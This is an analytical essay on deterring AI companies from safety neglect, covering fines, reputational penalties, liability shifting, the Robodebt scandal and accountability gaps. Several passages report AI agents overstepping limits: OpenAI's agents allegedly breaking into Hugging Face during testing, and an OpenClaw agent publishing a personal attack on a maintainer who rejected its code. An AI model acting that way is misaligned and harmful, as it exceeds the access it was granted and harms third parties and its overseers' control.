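The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, grades AI companies on their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. No company got more than a C+ in the July 2026 edition, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier safety commitments. The best grade in the July 2025 edition was also a C+. Public grading did not stop these companies from weakening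 their commitments, though they might have weakened them further without it.

### Why exposure loses its force

Repetition may be part of the problem. Each OSHA press release gave a local newspaper a new story about a new employer, while an annual index gives the same companies much the same grades, and a second C+ is less newsworthy than the first. Companies may also learn that bad publicity passes. The drop from 14 company reports to 7 fits this explanation, but the companies that declined gave other reasons. One said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses.

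More fundamentally, the company under scrutiny often controls the record of its own conduct. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Wan and colleagues think this is because good capability results attract customers, while risk results may attract lawsuits. Anthropic answered 27 of the index's 100 questions by saying the information was proprietary. If companies choose what to reveal, the public will blame them mainly for what they admit, and the most candid company may look the worst.

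OSHA and the facial-analysis auditors did not have this problem, because OSHA's own inspectors wrote the record and the auditors ran their own tests. In both cases the target could dispute the findings but could not withhold them. This probably does more than public boredom to explain why both worked better than the AI indices.

Exposure can also make its target more stubborn. The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that the leaders of a government criticised by a rival state can present the criticism as an attack on the nation, and may then gain support at home by refusing to change. Criticism from a friendly state is harder to dismiss, but friendly states are reluctant to offer it because they value the relationship. In *The Relational Politics of Shaming*, Terman and Voeten (2018) found that states were more lenient towards their strategic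 partners in the United Nations' reviews of human rights records, but that governments accepted a partner's criticism more often than similar criticism from other states.

Few customers will defend a software supplier out of patriotism, as citizens might defend their country, but public criticism could still backfire where investors, staff or politicians already distrust the critic. A company whose supporters see safety campaigners as enemies of progress may lose nothing by ignoring them, and may gain from a public quarrel. The same criticism would be more awkward for the company if it came from a large customer.

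### Smaller audiences with something to withhold

Defenders of exposure can reply that it works without a response from the general public. Most people in Georgia will not change their plans because a poultry plant lacked guardrails, but the plant's workers might. Johnson's results on unions and the loss of morale described by executives in Fisse and Braithwaite's study support this reply well. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but companies compete hard to hire them, which may give them comparable bargaining power.

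Buyers can also put pressure on companies. Johnson mentioned that Starbucks dropped a supplier after a press release about the supplier's safety violations. In the 2025 transparency index, companies that sold mainly to other businesses averaged more than twice the score of those that served both businesses and consumers. IBM, which advertises its models as trustworthy enough for business use, rose from 64 points to 95 in a year. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask how the developer trained and tested the model.

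This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only four business-focused companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39. The Stanford institute that houses the index also has a partnership with IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose the partnership and say it did not affect the scores. And buyers ask about the risks they would bear themselves. A bank may want to know whether a model leaks its customers' data, but it has less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon.

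When companies are embarrassed for not disclosing something, regulators can make disclosing it a legal duty. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 index influenced the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. The EU act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, one of the subjects on which voluntary disclosure has been worst. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored 11 points higher than the others in 2025, but the code had come out too recently to have caused much of that difference.

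OpenAI's restructuring shows how a legal duty can add to public pressure, and where that duty stops. In October 2025 the company signed an agreement with California's attorney general that left its nonprofit foundation in control of the new for-profit company. The two boards overlapped almost completely, and the agreement gave the foundation a year to add one director who did not sit on both. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, suspects the appointment was a public-relations move during the uproar after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The deadline would explain the timing just as well. The website concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent, since nine of the foundation's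 11 directors still sit on both boards. Critics can keep embarrassing OpenAI about those nine, but the attorney general asked for only one new director.

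## How large and how certain a punishment must be

Public criticism or a legal duty changes what a company does only if ignoring it would leave the company worse off than complying. Economists have a simple way to work out how large the penalty must be. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person offends if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and money in some other way. Offenders may have the same motives as other people but different amounts to gain or lose.

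### The deterrence condition

Suppose a company can save an amount *g* by skipping a safety test. There is a chance *p* that someone detects the skipped test and traces it to the company, which then faces a sanction *s*. If the company cares only about the average result, it will run the test when the expected sanction, *p* × *s*, is at least *g*.

Becker's model contains only the probability and the size of the punishment. But a company may still avoid the sanction after investigators catch it, for example by shifting the liability to someone else. If *e* is the chance of such an escape, the company suffers the sanction in only a share 1 − e of the cases that investigators detect. The condition becomes:

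care pays when p × s × (1 − e) ≥ g

If g is $10 million, p is 0.2 and the company cannot escape, the sanction must be at least $50 million. If the company has an even chance of escaping, the sanction must be at least $100 million. The table gives the smallest sufficient sanction, in millions of dollars, for other values of p and other chances of escape when neglect saves $10 million.

| Chance of detection | No escape | 50% chance of escape | 90% chance of escape |
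|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| 20% | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| 5% | 200 | 400 | 2,000 |

The chance of detection, p, is often low because most neglect does no visible harm. If skipping the test causes a failure one time in ten, and outsiders trace half of those failures to the skipped test, p is only 0.05. An inspector who checks whether companies run their tests can raise p without waiting for a failure.

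The formula treats the company as a single decision-maker, ignores shame, and gives a penalty ten years away the same weight as one due tomorrow. It also leaves out attitudes to risk, which Becker discusses at length. A 50% chance of losing $20 million and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion both cost $10 million on average, but a cautious manager would fear the billion-dollar loss more, while one who enjoys gambling would worry more about the $20 million loss.

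People with experience of the courts commonly say that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's model this is true only of offenders who like risk, and he cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the US that are consistent with this claim. Those crimes include burglary and car theft, so the estimates are weak evidence about executives. Still, a founder who has staked a company on an unproven technology may like risk more than the manager of a savings bank does.

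Making punishment more certain also costs more than making it larger. Catching more offenders takes police, inspectors and courts, whereas a fine costs society very little because it moves money from the offender to everyone else. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch almost none of them and impose enormous fines on the few who were caught. That policy fails with companies because their assets limit how much they can pay.

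### When the company cannot pay

Suppose the company that saves $10 million by skipping its test, with a 20% chance of detection, owns only $30 million. It cannot lose more than that, however large the fine, so its expected loss is at most $6 million and skipping the test is still profitable. To deter the company, the chance of detection would have to rise to at least one in three.

If a company cannot pay for all the harm it may cause, liability does not deter it from causing the part it cannot pay for. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. For example, a small AI developer might go bankrupt after a moderately serious accident. It would lose no more in a catastrophe, so it has little financial reason to spend extra on preventing one.

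Under Hammurabi's laws, the farmer who could not pay was sold. Modern courts send some people to prison, but they cannot imprison a company, and as Becker points out, prison costs the rest of society money as well as hurting the offender.

Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy. Experts discussed it at a congressional panel in October 2026, which Keith reported in *Panel* (2026). Their model was the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on insurance and liability for nuclear power. Insurance would provide money for victims, and an insurer could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. But the panellists noted that AI risks are hard to price, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. If insurers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, they have to charge both about the same, which gives neither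 a reason to take more care.

Large companies can pay more, but a government may not want to make them. When detection is unlikely, a fine large enough to deter may be more than the company can survive. The law professor John Coffee called this the "deterrence trap" in 1981. If the company failed, workers would lose their jobs, customers their supplier and lenders their money, although none of them skipped the test. A court that foresees this will probably impose a smaller fine, and the company can foresee that too. The *s* that influences its behaviour is the sanction it expects, which may be far below the legal maximum. A developer whose models run inside hospitals, banks and government offices could reasonably expect such leniency.

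Coffee proposed an "equity fine", in which a convicted company would issue new shares to a fund for victims of crime instead of paying cash. Existing shareholders would own less of the company, but it could keep operating. This would avoid much of the harm to bystanders. It would not help with judgment-proof companies, because shares in a company cannot be worth more than the company.

### When a fine becomes a price

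A fine that is too small can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with their children. The researchers counted late parents for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more, while the other four had no fine and served as a comparison. After 12 weeks the six centres dropped the fine, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

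The table averages their figures for late parents per centre per week.

| Centres | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled while the fine was in force and stayed high after it ended. The deterrence condition implied a small fall, because detection was certain and the fine made each delay slightly more expensive.

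Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents learned from the fine how little they risked by coming late. The contract did not specify a penalty for lateness, so parents who were late too often might have feared something serious, such as the centre refusing to keep their child. Once the centre announced the fine, they could conclude that the worst they faced was 10 shekels, less than the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter cost. Dropping the fine did not bring back the old uncertainty. Another common explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned her time into a service they could buy.

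The experiment was small, and the researchers do not claim that every fine has this effect. They think that probably nobody would come late if the fine were very large. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues tried to reproduce the result by describing a similar situation to people recruited online. In their initial results, fines reduced the lateness that people predicted for themselves, and they did not see the expected change in moral concerns. People may be poor judges of what they would actually do, so this does not refute the field study, but it does make it risky to assume that small fines generally backfire.

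*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) quotes a 2009 article in *The Times* of London that called the threat of fines from the UK's financial regulator "a footling expense". A company that knows the full price of breaking a rule can budget for it. Regulators can make this harder by keeping a heavier measure in reserve, such as withdrawing a licence, and by leaving companies unsure when they would use it.

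### What investors and customers add

The fine may also be the smaller part of what a company loses. When misconduct becomes public, customers may leave, lenders may charge more and suppliers may ask for payment in advance. These losses make up the reputational penalty, and the share price reflects investors' estimate of them.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 cases that US authorities brought against companies for misrepresenting their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The companies lost 38% of their market value on average as the news came out, but part of that fall corrected a price that false accounts had inflated. If false accounts had raised a company's value by $100 million, it typically lost that $100 million, another $36 million in expected legal penalties, and $271 million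 from damage to its reputation, which was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

The reputational figure is whatever remains after subtracting the other two parts, so it includes any error in estimating them. If investors overreacted to the news, for instance, the excess would count as lost reputation. The sample also contains only companies that the authorities caught, so it provides an estimate of s but only a rough guide to p. The authorities brought cases against about 0.3% of listed companies a year, and Karpoff and colleagues say nobody has solid information on how many others misrepresented their accounts.

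Shareholders bear most of the reputational penalty, so the managers' own losses matter more for deterrence. In a companion study, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed all 2,206 people whom the authorities had identified as responsible in such cases up to September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of them were explicitly fired. Prosecutors charged 28% with crimes, and the prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

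Later evidence is less reassuring. *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2018) estimates what senior managers gained and lost from suspected misconduct between 2003 and 2015, including bonuses, profits from trading shares, fines, lost salary and the fall in value of the shares they still held. The chief financial officer of OCZ Technology, for example, paid $130,000 in fines and repayments but lost about $7 million on his shares as the price fell from $10.60 to $1.16. His losses exceeded his gains by more than $3 million.

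The average manager also lost more than he gained, $26.7 million against $10 million. But 25.9% profited even though their misconduct was exposed. Companies fired only 39% of all the managers, and only 7% of those who profited. The managers who profited also held fewer shares, so they lost less when the share price fell.

The 39% and 93% figures come from rather different groups of managers. Karpoff and colleagues followed managers whom the authorities had named as responsible. Amiram and colleagues also included managers whose companies had faced a private lawsuit or had corrected their accounts, in some cases without anyone alleging fraud. In their sample, only 2.7% of the managers pursued by the US securities regulator came out ahead, compared with 32.1% of those whose companies had corrected their accounts. Weaker enforcement after 2003 may explain part of the difference. The simpler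 explanation is that managers suffer heavily only when an authority names them.

Amiram and colleagues then calculated how many of the same managers would have gained from misconduct on average at different chances of detection, assuming they knew their own gains and losses in advance. At a 95% chance, 28% would have gained. At 25%, one estimate for corporate fraud, just over half would have gained, and at 5%, 78% would have. They cite a survey in which 60% of chief financial officers thought that companies misreport because they believe nobody will notice. On these figures, more frequent detection would deter many managers whom existing penalties do not deter.

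### When the victims are outsiders

Reputational penalties depend on who gets hurt. Customers have reason to leave a bank that cheated its customers, but may feel no less safe with one that failed to stop strangers laundering money. Armour and colleagues tested this distinction in the UK, where regulators at the time published nothing about an investigation until they had finished it. The fine and the misconduct became public on the same day, and private lawsuits rarely followed, so it was easier to separate the legal penalty from the reputational one than in the US, where the news may come out over several years.

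The researchers estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market, and used this to predict their return around the announcement:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

The study covered 40 cases between 2001 and 2011. In the 26 cases where companies had harmed customers or investors, their shares fell by an average of 2.62% more than predicted over the three days around the announcement. In the other 14, where the victims did not trade with the company, the shares rose by 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Across all 40 cases, reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines. *The Times* was therefore wrong about misconduct that harmed customers or investors, but may have been right about the rest.

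With only 14 cases, the data cannot rule out a fall of about 2% when outsiders are the victims, though the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. The misconduct in these cases was also fairly technical. Half the companies had failed to report transactions properly, and four had inadequate checks against money laundering. A different kind of failure, such as a power cut or a theft of medical records, might repel customers even if it happened to someone else. But Armour and colleagues cite earlier American studies that also found small reputational losses when the victims were outsiders.

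An AI developer can easily harm people who have never bought anything from it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, before any customer was using the models. If customers and investors do not react to such harm, the legal penalty has to provide nearly all the deterrence. Suppose that deterring some piece of neglect takes a total loss of $50 million. A $5 million fine might be enough if the victims are customers and the reputational loss is nine times the fine, but the fine would have to be the full $50 million if the victims are outsiders. These figures are only an illustration, since Armour and colleagues found that the reputational loss did not depend on the size of the fine. In a column on VoxEU, a website for economic research, they also conclude that regulators should impose much greater penalties for harm to third parties.

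AI customers may react more strongly than bank customers did. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers might also break into a client's, so clients can learn something about their own risk from the incident. They would learn much less if a model helped a stranger commit fraud but worked perfectly for everyone else.

### Current penalties for AI developers

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed limit applies to providers with turnover below €500 million, including small start-ups that may not have €15 million.

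OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News reported in 2026, citing the company's finance chief. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. If neglect had a 20% chance of being detected and detection always led to the maximum fine, the expected fine would be $120 million, so the company would be better off taking care whenever neglect saved less than that. An even chance of escaping the fine after detection would halve that threshold to $60 million. A company of this size takes in nearly $400 million a week, so delaying an important model for a few weeks could plausibly cost it more than either amount. The Commission may also fine a company less than the maximum, which would lower both thresholds further.

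California's penalties look tiny by comparison. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the total would be:

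80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $400,000 in less than 11 minutes. With a 20% chance of detection, a penalty of that size would deter only neglect that saved the company $80,000 or less.

The court may count violations quite differently. About 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and counting one violation per agent would make the penalties for that attack alone $3.5 million. California also accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public about safety. If the court found one violation for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The $400,000 figure therefore illustrates how much the total depends on how violations are counted. No court has yet ruled that OpenAI violated anything.

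The state also asks for disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up any profits it gained through the alleged misconduct. On its own, disgorgement cannot deter a company that expects to get away with most of its neglect. A company that saves $10 million and has a 20% chance of having to return it still expects to keep $8 million. To remove that expected gain, the company would have to face a further penalty of $40 million if caught.

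An injunction may matter more than any of these sums. A court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and the company would have to comply even if it had decided it could afford the fines. The cost of complying would depend on the terms and on whether the court can check that OpenAI follows them.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord carries no legal penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

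There is a reasonable case for such an accord. Companies can adopt its commitments at once and revise them as the technology changes, while Congress may take years to pass a law. A competent outside auditor would also raise the chance of detecting neglect, which makes every other penalty more effective. A public promise can acquire some legal force as well. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission, told the congressional panel that the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices could apply to companies using AI. A developer that signed the accord and secretly ignored it might therefore face a claim for deceiving its customers.

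*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports Senator Richard Blumenthal's objection that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound". This is hard to answer, because a company has the most reason to leave the accord when care is most expensive. A deception claim would not help much, since a company that leaves openly has not deceived anyone.

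Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing where Blumenthal spoke, wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, which would raise the sanction. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked for more public information about incidents and about how well safeguards work, which would raise the chance of detection. The expected punishment is the sanction multiplied by the chance of detection, so stricter liability would do little about failures that never become known outside the company, and Hawley's proposal would need something like Painter's to work.

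## Ways of escaping blame

Even with stricter liability and fuller reporting, a responsible party could escape the loss after everyone knows about the failure. The deterrence condition represents this with *e*, the chance of escape. People and companies escape in four main ways: they leave the post, pass the loss to someone else, spread the fault until nobody holds much of it, or blame the machine. None of these requires bad faith, since an official may, for example, retire before an inquiry begins.

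### Leaving the post

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. The scheme spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and correctly reported no earnings while on benefits in the second half. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in each of those later fortnights, so the scheme calculated a debt she did not owe.

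Jones, in *Fearful and forceless*, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against 433,000 people. One of them was Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne. The benefits agency took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated by averaging had no legal basis. In July 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*.

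The royal commission sent the names of serving officials to the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of civil servants. It left out those who had already left, because nobody could sanction them. Departments and the responsible minister then added former officials, which brought the total to 16. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that twelve of them had breached the code of conduct, 97 times in all. Independent advisers recommended reprimands for five people, fines for three, demotions for two and a pay cut for one, with more than one penalty for some. One person retired before the penalty took effect, so four people were penalised.

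Eight of the twelve therefore escaped any formal sanction. An official who expected those odds would have to face three times the sanction to take as much care as if punishment were certain. The taskforce thought that several of the eight might well have been dismissed if they had still worked for the government, so not all of them were minor offenders. Some people resigned or retired during the inquiries, but others had left before they started. Ordinary turnover probably explains many of the departures, since several years passed between the decisions and the inquiries.

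Two of the eight had run the Department of Human Services, which administered the scheme. Gordon de Brouwer, head of the Australian Public Service Commission, attributed 12 breaches to Kathryn Campbell and 13 to her successor, Renée Leon, in a statement. Among other things, Campbell had failed to make sure that anyone sought legal advice on the scheme in 2017, and had restarted averaging that August when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be wrong. The inquiry did not substantiate allegations that she misled Cabinet or ordered work on legal advice to stop. Leon had misrepresented the department's legal position to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, and had been slow to seek and act on the Solicitor-General's opinion.

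Some of the former heads argued that the commissioner had no power to investigate them once they had left. Parliament amended the law in August 2024 to give him that power but did not let him punish them, so publicity was the only consequence he could still impose. De Brouwer named Campbell and Leon because he did not think it credible to hide findings about the people who had run the department. He withheld the other ten names because he thought people should not lose a new job over conduct that would not have led to their dismissal from the old one, and that fear of being named would make future inquiries more litigious.

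He also argued that the inquiries could deter misconduct without naming anyone, but this is doubtful. He said that the royal commission had already changed behaviour in the public service, but gave no measurements, and the OSHA press releases that improved safety at neighbouring workplaces did name the employer. The only other consequence for those who had left is that for five years they must disclose the breach if asked when they apply for government work. This duty does not apply to jobs outside government.

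The Robodebt royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body that opened in July 2023. In June 2024 the anti-corruption commission declined to investigate them. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* gives two reasons. New evidence was unlikely, and the anti-corruption commission could not impose a sanction, whereas the Public Service Commission could. The second reason was weak because the Public Service Commission could not punish anyone who had left the public service. The anti-corruption commission reopened the matter after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest.

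The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on 11 March 2026. Its *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The commission found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials of another department in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four and made no recommendations because it considered earlier reforms sufficient.

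The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided not to refer either official to prosecutors. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) says Withnell admitted that he wrote the changes that made the proposal appear free of averaging, and that he always knew it involved averaging. But witnesses before the commission must answer even if the answer incriminates them, and in return the law generally keeps those answers out of a criminal trial. Without such admissions, the commission did not think there was enough evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Forcing officials to explain themselves can therefore make it harder to punish them, as it did with Withnell.

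The commission heard its witnesses in private, partly to protect any later prosecution. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that the anti-corruption commission in New South Wales has held public hearings, and courts later convicted witnesses who appeared at them. In the end there was no prosecution to protect, so the public lost access to the hearings and gained nothing in return, though nobody could have been sure of that when they began.

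The obvious remedy is to penalise officials for their conduct even after they leave the job. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority was able to fine Carlos Abarca after he had left his post at TSB. British banks must also be able to reclaim bonuses from senior staff for at least seven years after awarding them. Australia could give its commissioner similar powers over former officials. Those powers would probably have affected the eight who escaped more than any increase in the penalties for people still in post.

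### Passing the loss to someone else

Those who ran Robodebt paid almost none of its cost. The taskforce noted that the government spent far more repairing the damage than it gained from the scheme. Taxpayers provided that money. Companies also have several ways to separate the person who decides from the person who pays.

Limited liability is the oldest of these ways to escape blame. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and a parent company is a shareholder in its subsidiaries. It can therefore put dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets and leave victims to claim against that subsidiary. In 1998 the US Supreme Court strengthened this protection by limiting when a parent must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. In a 2021 article, the finance researchers Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared subsidiaries affected by the decision with others that were not. They estimated that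 toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because companies spent less on pollution control rather than because they produced more. This is unusually direct evidence that people take less care when they can leave others to bear the loss.

Companies commonly promise to cover their directors' and executives' legal costs and settlements, and buy insurance in case the company cannot pay. The legal scholars Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found in 2006 that outside directors of American public companies almost never paid anything from their own pockets. There is a good reason for this protection, since few competent people would join a board if one lawsuit could take their house. But a loss that an insurer pays does little by itself to make a director careful. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority limits this protection by forbidding the firms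 it regulates to insure anyone against its fines or to pay an employee's fine.

AI suppliers can use contracts to pass losses on to their customers. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes new commercial terms from one of the largest suppliers that make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Suppose a bookkeeping firm runs an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, and the agent deletes a client's records. The client can sue the bookkeeping firm, which has already agreed not to hold the supplier responsible.

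Contract terms that make the customer bear the losses from an AI agent's failures are partly reasonable. The customer decides which accounts the agent can enter and whether anyone checks its work, so it can prevent some failures more easily than the supplier can. But the customer cannot retrain the model. If the fault is in the model, the contract puts the loss on someone who could neither find the fault nor fix it, and gives the supplier less reason to look for it.

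A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so a stranger whose computers the agent damages can still sue the supplier. The supplier may then demand the money from its customer if the contract allows. The terms depend on bargaining power. In 2023, when business customers worried about copyright claims, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to cover some of those claims. Large buyers may be able to negotiate similar promises about agents, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard terms.

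### Spreading the fault

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described and named the problem of many hands that Bovens discusses. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and what they knew. He rejected the easier solution of blaming whoever is at the top, because that person often did not know about the decision and could not have known. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats the person who objected the same as the person who hid the evidence. Judging officials individually is fairer, but it takes years and depends on records that the officials themselves keep.

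The Robodebt taskforce found several habits that made it difficult to judge who was to blame. Junior staff routinely forwarded material to their managers to protect themselves, sometimes without indicating that it was important, and took silence as approval. One senior official received an average of 4,000 emails a month and could easily have missed an important one. De Brouwer also criticised messages such as "we need to discuss", which let junior officials say they had passed on bad news but left no record of what it was, so their managers could deny knowing about it.

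De Brouwer did not accept "but I wasn't told" as an excuse for public servants. The anti-corruption commission was more forgiving of Scott Morrison, who started the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. The commission cleared him of corruption and attributed his failure to notice misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. The Greens, an opposition party, complained that the scheme's political and bureaucratic "architects" had escaped, according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026). Being misled is a good defence to a charge of corruption but a weaker answer to this complaint, because a minister can be careless without being corrupt.

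In an accountability sink, the person harmed cannot reach the many people who share responsibility for the harm. Dan Davies gives the example of an airline passenger who complains about a cancelled flight to a gate agent. The agent is following a policy and has no power to change it, and the people who wrote the policy never hear the complaint. Many people who received a Robodebt letter were in a similar position. They had to disprove a computer's calculation, often with payslips several years old, and the staff who answered their calls had not designed the calculation.

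Helen Nissenbaum had this worry about computers long before Robodebt. In 1996 she listed four barriers to accountability: the "many hands" involved in making software, treating bugs as nobody's fault, blaming the computer, and owners who profit from software while disclaiming responsibility for its harms. She thought better practice and law could overcome these barriers, and recommended making producers strictly liable for defective software.

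In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements make accountability unachievable however hard anyone tries. Their search returned 472 academic papers, and after following references from the relevant ones, they ended with 15 that discussed the question in depth. They also analysed 27 interviews with engineers, lawyers and researchers, originally conducted for a broader project. They drew 20 conditions in nine groups from the papers and interviews, and wrote a diagnostic question for each.

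The researchers tried the questions on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI agent carry out long tasks for its user. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. Nobody could identify the agent's operator for over a week, and about a quarter of the comments the maintainer saw took the agent's side. The table groups the conditions and gives an example of each kind the researchers detected.

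| What prevents accountability | Conditions | Detected | Example from OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people and firms involved | 4 | 4 | Hundreds of contributors and no designated owner |
| Nobody to punish | 3 | 3 | The agent is software, not a legal person |
| Unclear or unknown rules | 2 | 2 | Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies |
| Causes that nobody can trace | 2 | 2 | Nobody could establish why the agent wrote the attack |
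| No capacity for moral responsibility | 1 | 1 | The agent apologised, then carried on elsewhere |
| Speed, and changes over time | 2 | 2 | The attack appeared before anyone could intervene |
| Responsibility shifted to others | 4 | 3 | The software licence disclaims all liability |
| Claims that AI is ungovernable | 1 | 0 | None |
| Pressure for profit | 1 | 0 | None |

Three of the 17 conditions hold for every AI system, even one whose maker accepts full responsibility for it, so the total is less striking than it looks. These three are that software is not a legal person, is not a natural person and cannot understand punishment. An interviewee made the point by noting that if a dog bites someone, the victim sues the owner. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that OpenClaw is also an extreme choice, because they consider it the most autonomous agent system with public documentation. They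 used only three public sources, so they could also have missed conditions.

Their stronger claim, that effort cannot help, applies to rather little, since they conclude that new rules or different incentives could in principle overcome most of the conditions. The main exception is that a machine cannot itself be held accountable, which Nissenbaum would not have disputed. People who build AI systems often do not know which standards apply to them, the one finding from the interviews that was missing from the academic papers. A regulator could correct that fairly cheaply.

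Courts have long dealt with the problem of many hands through joint and several liability. If several parties together cause one harm, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them, and the one who pays must recover the others' shares. The victim doesn't have to work out who did what, and each party has a reason to watch the others. But the victim has to find at least one party who can pay, and the matplotlib maintainer could not find the operator.

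### Blaming the machine

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

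The same excuse is more tempting when an agent does something that nobody asked for. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company acknowledged that they were its own but attributed the attack to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", as Dickinson Wright reports. This may be an accurate technical description, but it leaves out the people who set the tasks, gave the agents access and chose the safeguards. The word "rogue", which senators used in the title of their hearing on the attack, has the same drawback, because it suggests that the agents escaped control even though the people in charge were careful.

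At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley objected to companies that describe their products as out of control while avoiding responsibility for the damage (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). He summarised their position as "the end of the world, but don't blame us". A warning that AI is dangerous can be an argument for regulation rather than an excuse, and several of the executives who give such warnings have asked for regulation. A company that says publicly that it may lose control of its agents will also find it harder to claim later that nobody could have expected the loss of control.

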